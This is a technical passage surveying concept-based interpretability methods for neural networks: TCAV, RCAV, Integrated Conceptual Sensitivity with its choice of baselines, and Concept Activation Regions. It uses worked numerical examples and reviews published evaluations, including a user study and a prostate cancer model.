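For each image xᵢ and its altered version xᵢ′, the analyst computes the shift dᵢ = f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) and writes the shifts as the rows of a matrix. If they all lie along one line, each row is a multiple of a single vector and the matrix has rank one. Real shifts never fit perfectly, so the analyst uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to measure how close they come. SVD finds the direction that accounts for as much of the shifts' total squared length as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so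 on. If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, the share that the best single direction leaves unexplained is

1 − σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Suppose one input shifts by (4, 0) and another by (0, 3). The best single direction, (1, 0), captures only the first shift, leaving 9/25, or 36%, of the total squared length unexplained. No single vector can describe both shifts, whatever the choice of examples, classifier or step length, so this limit applies to TCAV and α-TCAV as well as RCAV.

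Pfau and colleagues report a value of 37% for one layer. According to their formula as printed, this is the share of the shift that a single direction leaves unexplained, but they may have meant the share it explains. The fit is far from perfect on either reading, yet the method still ordered 89% of the pairs correctly at that layer. This is possible because the check measures how well one vector describes the change in the activations, not how well it predicts the change in the output, and the head's output may depend little on much of what the vector misses.

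Even if the matrix of shifts has rank one, a single vector may not add the concept to every input. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of the four animals, suppose that adding stripes turns a lion's activations, (1, 5), into a tiger's, (1, 1), and a cow's, (5, 1), into a zebra's, (5, 5). The shifts are (0, −4) and (0, 4), which lie on one line, so the matrix has rank one. But any vector that moves the lion toward the tiger moves the cow away from the zebra. The analyst therefore also has to check that the shifts point in the same direction and, because RCAV uses the same α for every input, that they have similar lengths.

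Researchers can also steer a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2, each computed by averaging the differences between activations with and without the behaviour. On average, adding the vector changed behaviour as intended, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the samples, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions.

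*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account, concludes that a single linear direction is too simple for many behaviours. The evidence is a correlation across behaviours in one model. But adding the average shift can push the output for some inputs away from the behaviour the vector stands for, and that alone is a good reason to treat RCAV's scores for single inputs with care.

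The rank-one check requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. An analyst who has such pairs can also measure the concept's effect on the output without a concept vector. The check is therefore most useful for deciding whether a vector is good enough to use on other inputs that have no altered version.

### Steps beyond natural activations

A long step can produce activations that no real input would cause. The head will still compute an output for them, but that output may be a poor guide to how the network treats real images. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that a steering vector's effect rises with its strength to a peak and then falls, while the text becomes less coherent. If an RCAV score changes sign at a large α, the cause could be a genuine nonlinear effect of the concept or the unrealistic activations produced by the long step.

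The same α can also be a short step in one layer and a long one in another, because activations differ in size. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the step as a fraction of the length of each input's activation vector. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts, limits each step to a tenth of the average distance between the input's activations and their nearest natural neighbours, so inputs in crowded regions move less than inputs in sparse ones. The same limit worked in 119 settings without adjustment.

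Other researchers limit the level of the concept itself. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, look for combinations of concepts that would correct a classifier's mistake. They never raise a concept above the highest level in the data used to learn it, and they don't add a concept that the image already contains. In the two-neuron example, the most strongly striped example has a concept reading of 10.6. Picture B starts at 5.8, so a step of 5 would take it to 10.8, just outside the range. B's logit change turns negative at a step of about 3.3, though, so in this case the change of sign is not merely a result of leaving the range. (The rule against adding a concept twice would exclude B altogether, because it is already on the striped side of the boundary.)

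Activations can be unnatural even when the concept reading stays within its natural range, because its combination with the rest of the layer may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc although each coordinate is within its usual range. They also found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations in practice, including one that moves activations along a single average direction.

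Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't use. In the second case, the output may change as the analyst expected, but for a reason that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. A very small step reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the slope in an unnatural direction still depends on how the network responds to activations it doesn't normally produce. The direction may also be wrong, since *Navigating Neural Space* shows that the vector that best separates the examples can diverge from the concept's own direction. When it does, a longer step ends further from where the concept would have taken the input.

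Changing the image instead of the activations has the same problem. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) measures the distance from altered activations to their nearest natural neighbours, and reports that concept steps inside the network disturbed activations less than standard alterations of the input image did. The altered images used as ground truth in RCAV's benchmarks could also have this problem, especially if the change in texture or contrast is larger than any in the training data.

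## Adding up a concept's effect along a path from a baseline

Schrouff and colleagues proposed Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) in 2021. It adds up a concept's effect along the path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, whereas RCAV starts at the input and moves forward. ICS is designed to avoid gradient saturation, a weakness of slopes.

### Gradient saturation

A network's output can be flat around an input even when the input's features raised the output a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a method based on the slope gives x no credit, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

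Class probabilities saturate because they can't go above 1. In a two-class network, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit margin. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A concept can therefore have a tiny sensitivity in the pictures that the network classifies with the highest probability. Logits don't have this ceiling, but they can also flatten because the neurons in the head are nonlinear.

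### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, uses the slopes along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

F is the network's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in the i-th number from baseline to input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with the average slope at 20 to 300 points along the line.

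The scores of all the input numbers add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Curved paths also have this property, but Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit differently. If the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each of them half.

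### The ICS formula

ICS applies the same idea to a concept direction inside the network:

ICS(x) = (f(x) − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + t(f(x) − a′))·v dt

Here a′ is the baseline's activation vector, and v is the CAV scaled to length one. Schrouff and colleagues apply the formula to the class probability, so h(a) is now the probability instead of the logit. The first factor is the distance between the baseline and the input in the concept direction, and the second is the average concept sensitivity along the line between them. ICS is the integrated-gradients score that the concept direction would get if it were one of the axes of the activation space.

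The two-neuron network from the first worked example shows how ICS differs from a slope. The table uses the zebra logit, to keep the arithmetic simple, and a baseline with activations (0, 0).

| Picture | Sensitivity at the picture | Distance along v | Average sensitivity on the path | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| C | −0.6 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |

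The slope for picture C is negative, but stripes raised the logit on average along the path from the baseline. ICS is therefore closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much the stripes contributed.

The class score is the average ICS over the inputs of the class, so opposite effects can cancel.

The ICS scores of several concepts need not add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients add up because the axes are perpendicular and together cover the whole space, but an analyst picks concepts for their meaning, so the concepts' CAVs can overlap or leave parts of the space uncovered. In picture B, the logit is 10.5 higher than at the baseline, and "striped" gets 8.7. If a second concept, "black and white", had the CAV (1, 0), it would get 5 × 3 = 15, and the two scores would add up to 23.7. A single score can also exceed the total change. For picture C, ICS is 7.0, but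 the logit rose by 5.5. Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw an ICS above 1 for class probabilities, but the formula allows it.

### Choosing a baseline

A baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information, and common choices are a black image, a white image, random noise or the average of many images. Whether a network treats such an image as uninformative is a separate matter. Schrouff and colleagues checked this for their network that tells horizontal bars from vertical ones:

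| Baseline | Probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|
| White image | 100% |
| Average of all images | 66% |
| Black image | 62% |
| Random noise | 60% on average, but close to 0% or 100% for individual samples |
| Activations chosen to make the network undecided | 50% |

This network confidently classifies a white image as "vertical", so a score measured from that baseline reflects the difference between the input and a vertical bar.

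Language models have a similar problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that integrated gradients for text usually start from a vector of zeros or a padding symbol, but models aren't trained to treat either as missing information. The paper's model is trained to fill in masked words, so the mask symbol is a natural baseline, but models trained only to predict the next word have no equivalent symbol.

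Schrouff and colleagues also propose two baselines that remove only the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline moves the input's activations a = f(x) backwards by a fixed amount λ, giving a′ = a − λv. The concept-occluding baseline moves them to the boundary between the positive and negative concept examples, so the distance depends on the input. This baseline changes the scores of the three zebra pictures from 8.0, 8.7 and 7.0 to −0.2, 1.8 and 0.4. Picture A's score is now negative because it lies just on the unstriped side of the boundary, and so has slightly fewer stripes than its baseline.

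### Removing a concept and adding it

With the concept-forgetting baseline, the integral disappears. The difference between the input and the baseline is λv, so the first factor of the formula is λv·v = λ, because v has length one. A point on the path is a − λv + tλv, and by the chain rule the output there changes with t at the rate λ∇h·v. Multiplying the integral by λ therefore adds up the rate of change of h from t = 0 to t = 1, which gives

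ICS(x) = h(a) − h(a − λv)

The score is how much probability the input would lose if its activations moved back by λ. Computing it takes two evaluations of the head and no gradients.

A forward step of the same length, as in RCAV, measures h(a + λv) − h(a), the effect of adding the concept. This equals ICS if the head is linear, but otherwise the two can even have opposite signs. For the earlier function h(t) = t − t² at t = 0.3, a step of 1 in either direction lowers the output, so ICS is +1.4 and the forward step gives −0.6.

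Saturation makes the difference larger. Suppose a two-class network gives a picture a zebra probability of 0.98, which is a logit margin of about 4, and stripes account for all of this margin. Doubling the stripes would raise the probability by less than 0.02, while removing them would lower it by 0.48. Removal is therefore more informative for explaining a confident prediction.

Schrouff and colleagues note that a very small λ makes all scores small, while a very large one can change the prediction so much that every direction seems relevant. They used λ = 100 in one set of experiments and left tuning it to future work. They didn't require v to have length one with this baseline, so 100 can't be read as a distance.

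Moving the activations back doesn't necessarily remove the concept from the picture. Schrouff and colleagues reflected an input's activations across the concept boundary, so that the concept was absent according to the CAV. They could find an image with these activations that looked identical to the original, with the concept still visible, and the network's prediction for it was unchanged.

### The last layer of a two-class network

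ICS has another closed form for the last layer of a two-class network if the baseline is the nearest point at which the network is undecided. Let w be the weight vector of the class, θ the angle between w and v, and p the probability of the class. The path from the baseline to the input runs along w. Each unit of movement along w is cos θ units in the concept direction, and the slope in the concept direction is cos θ times the slope along w. Each of the two factors in the ICS formula therefore contributes one cos θ, and what remains is the change in probability:

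ICS(x) = cos²θ · (p − 0.5)

If the angle is 60° and the probability is 0.9, the score is 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.10.

The reversed vector, −v, is at 120° to w. Its cosine is −0.5, so the square is still 0.25 and the score is still 0.10. "Striped" and "unstriped" therefore get the same score for the same picture. If stripes favour the class, the picture has more of them than the baseline. That is a gain of something helpful for "striped" and a loss of something harmful for "unstriped", and both count as positive.

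The same happens with any baseline that stays the same when v is reversed, including a black image and the concept-occluding baseline, but not with the fixed step of the concept-forgetting baseline. So a positive ICS doesn't show that the concept favours the class. An analyst can check whether it does by reporting the formula's two factors separately, since the average sensitivity does change sign when v is reversed.

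The squared cosine also explains why ICS gives irrelevant concepts scores of almost zero. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/2,048 with any given w. With a linear head, TCAV gives such a direction a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the sign of w·v.

### Coloured bars

Schrouff and colleagues tested this prediction on their bar-orientation network. The network encodes colour but doesn't use it, because colour and orientation were independent in its images. Switching a bar's colour changed the output by only about 0.001 on average.

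TCAV nevertheless found colour significant in two of the three layers. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but they mostly had the same sign within a layer, and TCAV counts signs and ignores sizes. Colour seemed to favour "vertical" in the first two layers and work against it in the third. ICS scored colour close to 0, and orientation about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones.

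The dataset comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019), which reported a different result for TCAV. When Goyal and colleagues balanced the colours, TCAV assigned no importance to colour. It failed only when they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Colour then got a TCAV score of 1.0, even though the network still learned to ignore it. They suspected that the correlation had caused the error. Schrouff and colleagues' result suggests that TCAV can fail without such a correlation, though it may well make failure more likely.

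A second network, which Schrouff and colleagues trained to classify bars by colour, is an easier case because its layers hardly encode orientation. In the last layer, the CAV for orientation separated vertical bars from horizontal ones no better than chance, so an analyst who checked the CAV's accuracy first would not go on to compute a score.

### Objects pasted into scenes

The BAM dataset, from *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), allows a similar test with more realistic pictures. It combines each of ten objects, such as dogs and backpacks, with each of ten scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, by pasting the object into the scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene. Removing the objects reduced the object network's accuracy to chance but slightly raised the scene network's,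 from 94.0% to 95.5%. So "dog" should matter for the first network's predictions but not for the second's.

The model contrast score is the difference between a concept's scores in the two networks. TCAV had the best contrast score in Yang and Kim's comparison, ahead of six methods that attribute the output to pixels, including integrated gradients. Yang and Kim also varied how good a clue the dog was to the scene, by pasting dogs into every picture in between one and ten of the scene classes. TCAV's contrast scores followed the network's actual reliance on the dog more closely than any other method's did.

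Schrouff and colleagues compared TCAV with ICS on three objects and three scenes. The ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, a higher contrast is better. The table gives the range of the six median contrasts at four depths of ResNet-50.

| Layer | TCAV | ICS, concept-forgetting | ICS, black image | ICS, undecided network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
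| Early | 0.04 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.25 | not reported | not reported |
| Middle | 0.37 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Late | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.04 to 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Last | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.92 | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.06 |

In the late and last layers, ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline is clearly better than TCAV. Its 95% intervals exclude zero for all six concepts, while TCAV's contrast for most of them could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which examples are sampled. In these layers the head is linear or nearly linear, and irrelevant concepts should get TCAV scores of 0 or 1 by chance.

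ICS's advantage doesn't extend to the earlier layers. In the middle layer, TCAV's medians are fairly close to their ideal, and ICS barely separates the two networks for objects. In the early layer, only one of the six ICS intervals excludes zero, compared with two for TCAV. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that ICS is the more faithful global measure. Their results support this for deep layers with a suitable baseline.

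The results depend heavily on the baseline. The contrast for "bamboo forest" in the last layer is 0.92 with the concept-forgetting baseline, 0.21 with a black image and 0.03 with activations that leave the network undecided. Readers therefore can't interpret an ICS score without knowing its baseline, and scores from different baselines aren't comparable.

A different test also supports adding up gradients along a path. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) inserts and deletes concept vectors in one layer of a vision model and measures how strongly concepts in the next layer respond. Integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods tested.

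### The number of concept examples

ICS depends heavily on how well the CAV fits, because an error in the CAV's direction enters the score twice. In the two-class formula, a CAV 60° away from a perfectly aligned concept reduces the score by three quarters. When a layer has many more neurons than there are concept examples, many directions separate the examples equally well, and most of them are far from the right one.

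Schrouff and colleagues tested this on the coloured bars by reducing the examples per neuron from 30 to 0.1, and the contrast score of ICS fell from 45% to 15%. In the wide early layers of large networks, scores could fall below 0.1% even for relevant concepts. Some layers of ResNet-50 have hundreds of thousands of activations, while an analyst may have only about a hundred pictures of the concept.

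They repaired part of the damage by adding altered copies of the concept pictures, flipped or with changed brightness, contrast and colours. With the concept-forgetting baseline, this raised the contrast of ICS in most layers, especially the deeper ones, but with a black image it helped only marginally. TCAV's contrast did not improve consistently, which fits *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, where more concept examples stabilised the CAVs but not always the sign count.

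A low ICS can therefore mean either that the concept is irrelevant or that the CAV is poor. This ambiguity makes one of Schrouff and colleagues' results on ordinary photographs hard to interpret. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 to the players' perceived race and 0.85 to their perceived gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were no different from those of meaningless concepts. But the classifier behind the CAV for race was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game-related concepts, so we should expect a low ICS even if race mattered. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove the network is unbiased.

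### The user study

Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether the scores help people predict what a network will do. They showed 40 hand-picked images to each of 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. For each image, participants first said whether they would label it "zebra" themselves, and then whether they expected the network to. All participants knew the network's overall accuracy and had seen a few training images and example predictions.

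The first group received no explanations. The second saw global explanations, which were the ICS scores across the whole zebra class for six concepts, including "animal", "striped" and "savannah". The third saw these and the local ICS scores for each image.

| Explanations | Participants | Accuracy in predicting the network | Agreement between participants (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
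| Global | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Global explanations didn't help and may have done slight harm (p = 0.03, without correction for multiple tests). Adding the local scores clearly helped. The last column shows how much participants agreed about the network's predictions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Schrouff and colleagues caution that the task favours local explanations, because each question concerns a single image and many of the images were unusual cases. A global explanation might be more useful for deciding whether to trust a network at all, but the study didn't test this. The study also had no group that saw only local explanations, although some participants in the third group said they had weighted the local scores by the global ones.

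Explanations helped least on images the network misclassified, where they would be most valuable. On images that the network classified correctly, judged by the participants' own majority label, accuracy rose from 0.66 without explanations to 0.84 with both kinds. On the 11 images the network got wrong, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not statistically significant. Some participants wondered whether scores near zero meant that the network had rejected "zebra", or only that the six concepts had missed what mattered.

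Participants could also have done well by treating high scores as a sign that the network had predicted "zebra", without learning anything about the role of stripes. This is because ICS is calculated from the network's output for the image, and in the two-class formula it is a constant times (p − 0.5). A fourth group that saw only the sum of the scores, without the concept names, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

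## Representing a concept as a region instead of a direction

TCAV, α-TCAV, RCAV and ICS all represent a concept as a single vector. Concept Activation Regions (CAR), which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, uses a region of the activation space instead. The region can have a curved boundary and consist of several separate pieces, so it can capture concepts that no single direction separates. But CAR's class score, TCAR, doesn't measure how the concept affects the output.

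### Four clusters on a square

In the earlier example of the four animals, the corners of the square are (1, 1) for tigers, (5, 5) for zebras, (1, 5) for lions and (5, 1) for cows. A linear head could use these logits:

- tiger: 6 − a₁ − a₂
- zebra: a₁ + a₂ − 6
- lion: a₂ − a₁
- cow: a₁ − a₂

At each corner, the correct species gets 4, the species at the opposite corner gets −4 and the other two get 0.

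No line can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. A separating line would need v·a + b to be positive at the tiger and zebra corners and negative at the lion and cow corners. Each pair of corners adds up to (6, 6), so adding the values within each pair would require v·(6, 6) + 2b to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A line can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly, by cutting off one corner.

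Training does not prevent this arrangement. It penalises the network for confusing species but uses no labels for stripes, so it does not specifically push the network to put all striped animals on one side of a flat boundary.

### The concept density

CAR starts from a kernel, a function κ that measures how close two activation vectors are. The Gaussian kernel is

κ(a, a′) = exp(−γ²‖a − a′‖²)

It equals 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. With N positive examples xᵢ⁺ and N negative examples xᵢ⁻, the concept density at a point a is

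ρ(a) = (1/N) Σ κ(a, f(xᵢ⁺)) − (1/N) Σ κ(a, f(xᵢ⁻))

It is positive where the concept examples are closer or more numerous, and negative where the others are.

With one example of each species (N = 2) and γ = 1/4, the kernel values at the tiger corner, (1, 1), are as follows.

| Example | Striped? | Squared distance | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (1, 1) | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Zebra (5, 5) | Yes | 32 | 0.135 |
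| Lion (1, 5) | No | 16 | 0.368 |
| Cow (5, 1) | No | 16 | 0.368 |

The density is (1 + 0.135)/2 − (0.368 + 0.368)/2 = 0.20. It is also 0.20 at the zebra corner, and −0.20 at the lion and cow corners. The density is positive wherever both activations are below 3 or both are above 3, so the striped region is two opposite quarters of the plane.

The result depends on γ. At γ = 0.05 the density at the tiger corner is only 0.0008, because all four examples seem almost equally close. If γ is very large, each example affects only its immediate surroundings. A density near zero is also ambiguous, since the point could be far from all the examples or equally close to both kinds.

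With the linear kernel, κ(a, a′) = a·a′, the density becomes a·(average positive − average negative), which is the reading along a difference-of-means CAV before scaling. Here both averages are (3, 3), so this density is zero everywhere.

### From the density to a class score

CAR replaces the assumption of a flat boundary with a more general one that Crabbé and van der Schaar call concept smoothness. A layer encodes a concept if its activation space splits into a region where the concept is mostly present and one where it is mostly absent, and if nearby points in a densely populated area fall in the same region.

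The density could define the region by its sign, but computing it requires a sum over all the concept examples for every new input. CAR therefore fits a support vector classifier with the same kernel. The classifier gives each example a weight, which is zero for many of them, and places a in the concept's region if

Σ wᵢ⁺ κ(a, f(xᵢ⁺)) − Σ wᵢ⁻ κ(a, f(xᵢ⁻)) + b > 0

In the four-cluster example, symmetry makes all the weights equal and b zero, so the region is the same as before. The class score is a count:

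TCAR score = (number of inputs in the class whose activations lie in the region) / (number of inputs in the class)

For "striped", the score is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows. A similar score compares two concepts by dividing the number of inputs in both regions by the number in at least one of them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR gives the same explanations after any change to the layer that preserves distances, such as a rotation, provided that the kernel depends only on distance. This is reassuring because a network with a rotated layer and a head that undoes the rotation computes the same outputs. Some CAVs share this property. A difference-of-means CAV, for example, rotates along with the gradient, so its sensitivities don't change either. The guarantee doesn't cover stretching. Doubling one neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the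 network's outputs unchanged but alters the distances, which may change the region.

TCAR scores also vary with the choice of random examples. For one ResNet-50 layer, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curve in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* gives a variance of 0.193/N, where N is the number of random examples, with practically no plateau. This variance is higher than that of TCAV with logistic regression when N is small, but lower when N is above about 115. For "male" in the income model, the remaining standard deviation is about 0.07, compared with 0.31 for TCAV with a support vector machine. However, the time needed to compute a CAR grows with the square of N, while the time for a CAV grows linearly.

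### Maps of where a concept appears

To find which pixels led the encoder to place a picture in the striped region, Crabbé and van der Schaar apply a pixel attribution method to the concept density ρ(f(x)) instead of the class output. Their experiments use integrated gradients. The pixel scores add up to the picture's density minus that of a baseline image, which is black for handwritten digits and a blurred copy of the picture for photographs of birds. Pixels with positive scores moved the picture's activations towards the concept examples, and pixels with negative scores moved them away.

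The support vector classifier can't replace the density here because its output jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no useful gradient. Crabbé and van der Schaar first tried a density based only on the examples with nonzero weights, but the Gaussian kernel falls so fast with distance that the scores often vanished. So they used all the examples and tuned γ so that the sign of the density separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

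They checked the maps by correlating them with one another. In the digit network, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71, which is plausible because every digit labelled as having a loop is also labelled as curved. In the bird network, the maps for striped and solid backs had a correlation of −0.86. Both concepts depend on the bird's back, but they exclude each other.

The concept maps had correlations of only −0.10 to 0.19 with ordinary integrated gradients for the true class. Crabbé and van der Schaar count this as a success because it shows that the maps are specific to the concept. But the maps don't involve the head, so they can locate what the encoder responds to as stripes but not show whether those stripes affected the label.

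### Do real layers need curved boundaries?

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared CAR classifiers with linear CAV classifiers on three datasets:

- MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, with four concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line";
- ECG, a set of heartbeat recordings that a network classifies as normal or abnormal, with four types of abnormal beat as concepts;
- CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

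The classifiers for each concept were trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the training data and tested on 100 new inputs. CAR was substantially more accurate than CAVs overall, especially in the later layers. Its average accuracy was 93% in the last layer before the logits of the bird network, an Inception V3. The gap was smaller in a ResNet-50 trained on the same birds, where accuracy was 89% for CAR and 87% for CAVs.

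The boundary's shape may not explain the whole difference, because the two classifiers were also fitted differently. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the CAVs by stochastic gradient descent and the CARs with a standard support vector solver. Fitting both linear and Gaussian kernels with the same solver would better isolate the effect of the boundary's shape.

The width of the layer also affects whether a flat boundary can separate a concept. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that, late in training, the class averages in the last layer before the logits tend to become equally far apart. Four points on a plane can't all be equally far apart, but with a third neuron they can, for example with tigers at (1, 1, 4), zebras at (5, 5, 4), lions at (1, 5, 0) and cows at (5, 1, 0). The third neuron separates striped from unstriped animals,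 so a flat boundary is enough. A flat boundary can also separate the four species into any other two groups.

According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a perfect arrangement of this kind is possible only if the classes outnumber the neurons by at most one. The MNIST network has ten digits but only five neurons in this layer, so it is an unusually favourable case for CAR. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons for 200 species, which fits the small gap there. But the Inception V3 layer is just as wide and the gap was larger, so width isn't the full explanation. The equal spacing is also an idealised end state, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that layers can approach it unevenly. Even perfect spacing applies only to whole classes, so it doesn't guarantee a flat boundary for a concept that varies within a class.

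In a wide layer, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the examples used to fit it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tested 148 concepts in layers with far more neurons than examples, and linear classifiers separated the training examples perfectly for every concept. This is little evidence that they would work on new inputs, so Crabbé and van der Schaar's accuracy on held-out data is the more useful comparison. A curved boundary can also overfit. In their MNIST tests, one alternative to the Gaussian kernel classified all the training examples correctly but did worse on new ones.

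Even with a curved boundary, each input is either inside or outside the region. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, object that real concepts overlap. They compute a separate concept vector for each image and study how the vectors are distributed. In one object detection network, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks partly mixed, and single concepts split into subgroups such as near and distant cars. CAR can handle the subgroups, since a region can have several pieces. It also tolerates some errors at the boundary, but the TCAR score doesn't measure how many inputs lie where two concepts overlap.

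### Agreement with human annotations

To test TCAR itself, Crabbé and van der Schaar computed TCAR and TCAV scores for each class and concept, again in the last layer before the logits. They correlated these scores with the share of each class's inputs that have the concept according to human annotations.

| Dataset | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECG | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CUB | 0.86 | 0.52 |

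For instance, TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 to curvature. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR reflects the true association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV does.

For two of the datasets, this test is close to a test of whether the layer can identify the class. In Crabbé's published code, each MNIST concept is a list of digits. "Loop" means 0, 2, 6, 8 or 9, so every 2 counts as having a loop, even if the writer didn't draw one, and the annotated share is always 0 or 1. A classifier that recognises the digits can reproduce these labels without detecting any loops. A group of digits with nothing in common might score nearly as well on this test.

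The bird labels have the same limitation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prepared them with a procedure from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). If annotators saw black wings in more than half of the photographs of crows, the procedure labels every photograph of a crow as having black wings. Some images therefore have labels for features that aren't visible in them, as *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls these "by-class" labels and the original annotations, which describe individual photographs, "by-instance" labels. Repeating the test with the by-instance labels would better show whether the regions track visible features or only species.

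### TCAR doesn't use the head

More seriously, TCAR measures how often a concept is present in a class, not whether it influences the output. The support vector classifier uses only the encoder's activations and the concept labels, and TCAR groups inputs by their true class. Replacing the head's weights with random ones would ruin the network's predictions but leave every TCAR score unchanged.

Suppose an analyst applied TCAR to Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, where 90% of the vertical bars were green but the network had learned to ignore colour. If a region classifier recognised green correctly, the TCAR score of "green" for vertical bars would be 0.9. That score would describe the images correctly but would be wrong as an explanation of the network's output.

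The comparison with annotations can't reveal this error because it scores a method on how well it tracks a concept's presence, not its influence. Every bird has a beak, so "has a beak" would have an annotated share of 1 for every species, although it can't help a network tell species apart. A perfect measure of influence would show that the concept has none, and would therefore do worse in the comparison. Crabbé and van der Schaar reduced this problem by choosing concepts closely tied to particular classes, which they expected to matter to the networks, but they didn't check this by changing the concepts in the inputs. TCAV's score for yellow wings on crows looks like a mistake, but without such a check it could also reflect an odd feature of the network.

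One of their robustness tests illustrates the difference. They altered MNIST images slightly, in the way that would shift the network's prediction the most. When all the test images were altered, TCAR still had a correlation of 0.90 with the annotations. This stability is good in a measure of presence, since a loop in the original image is still there after the change. But it could be a fault in a measure of influence, because an explanation of the output should change if the output changes.

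### Prostate cancer grades

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used CAR to test whether a network had rediscovered a medical concept. They trained the network on data from 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which men died of the disease. Its inputs included age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which pathologists assign from the appearance of the tissue. The concepts were the five grades that doctors use to estimate how likely the cancer is to spread.

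The classifiers recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy. TCAR linked higher grades to death, and the feature maps ranked the Gleason scores as the most important inputs for identifying the grades. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had implicitly learned the grading system.

These classifiers used a linear kernel, so their boundaries were flat. The case therefore provides no evidence that concepts need curved regions.

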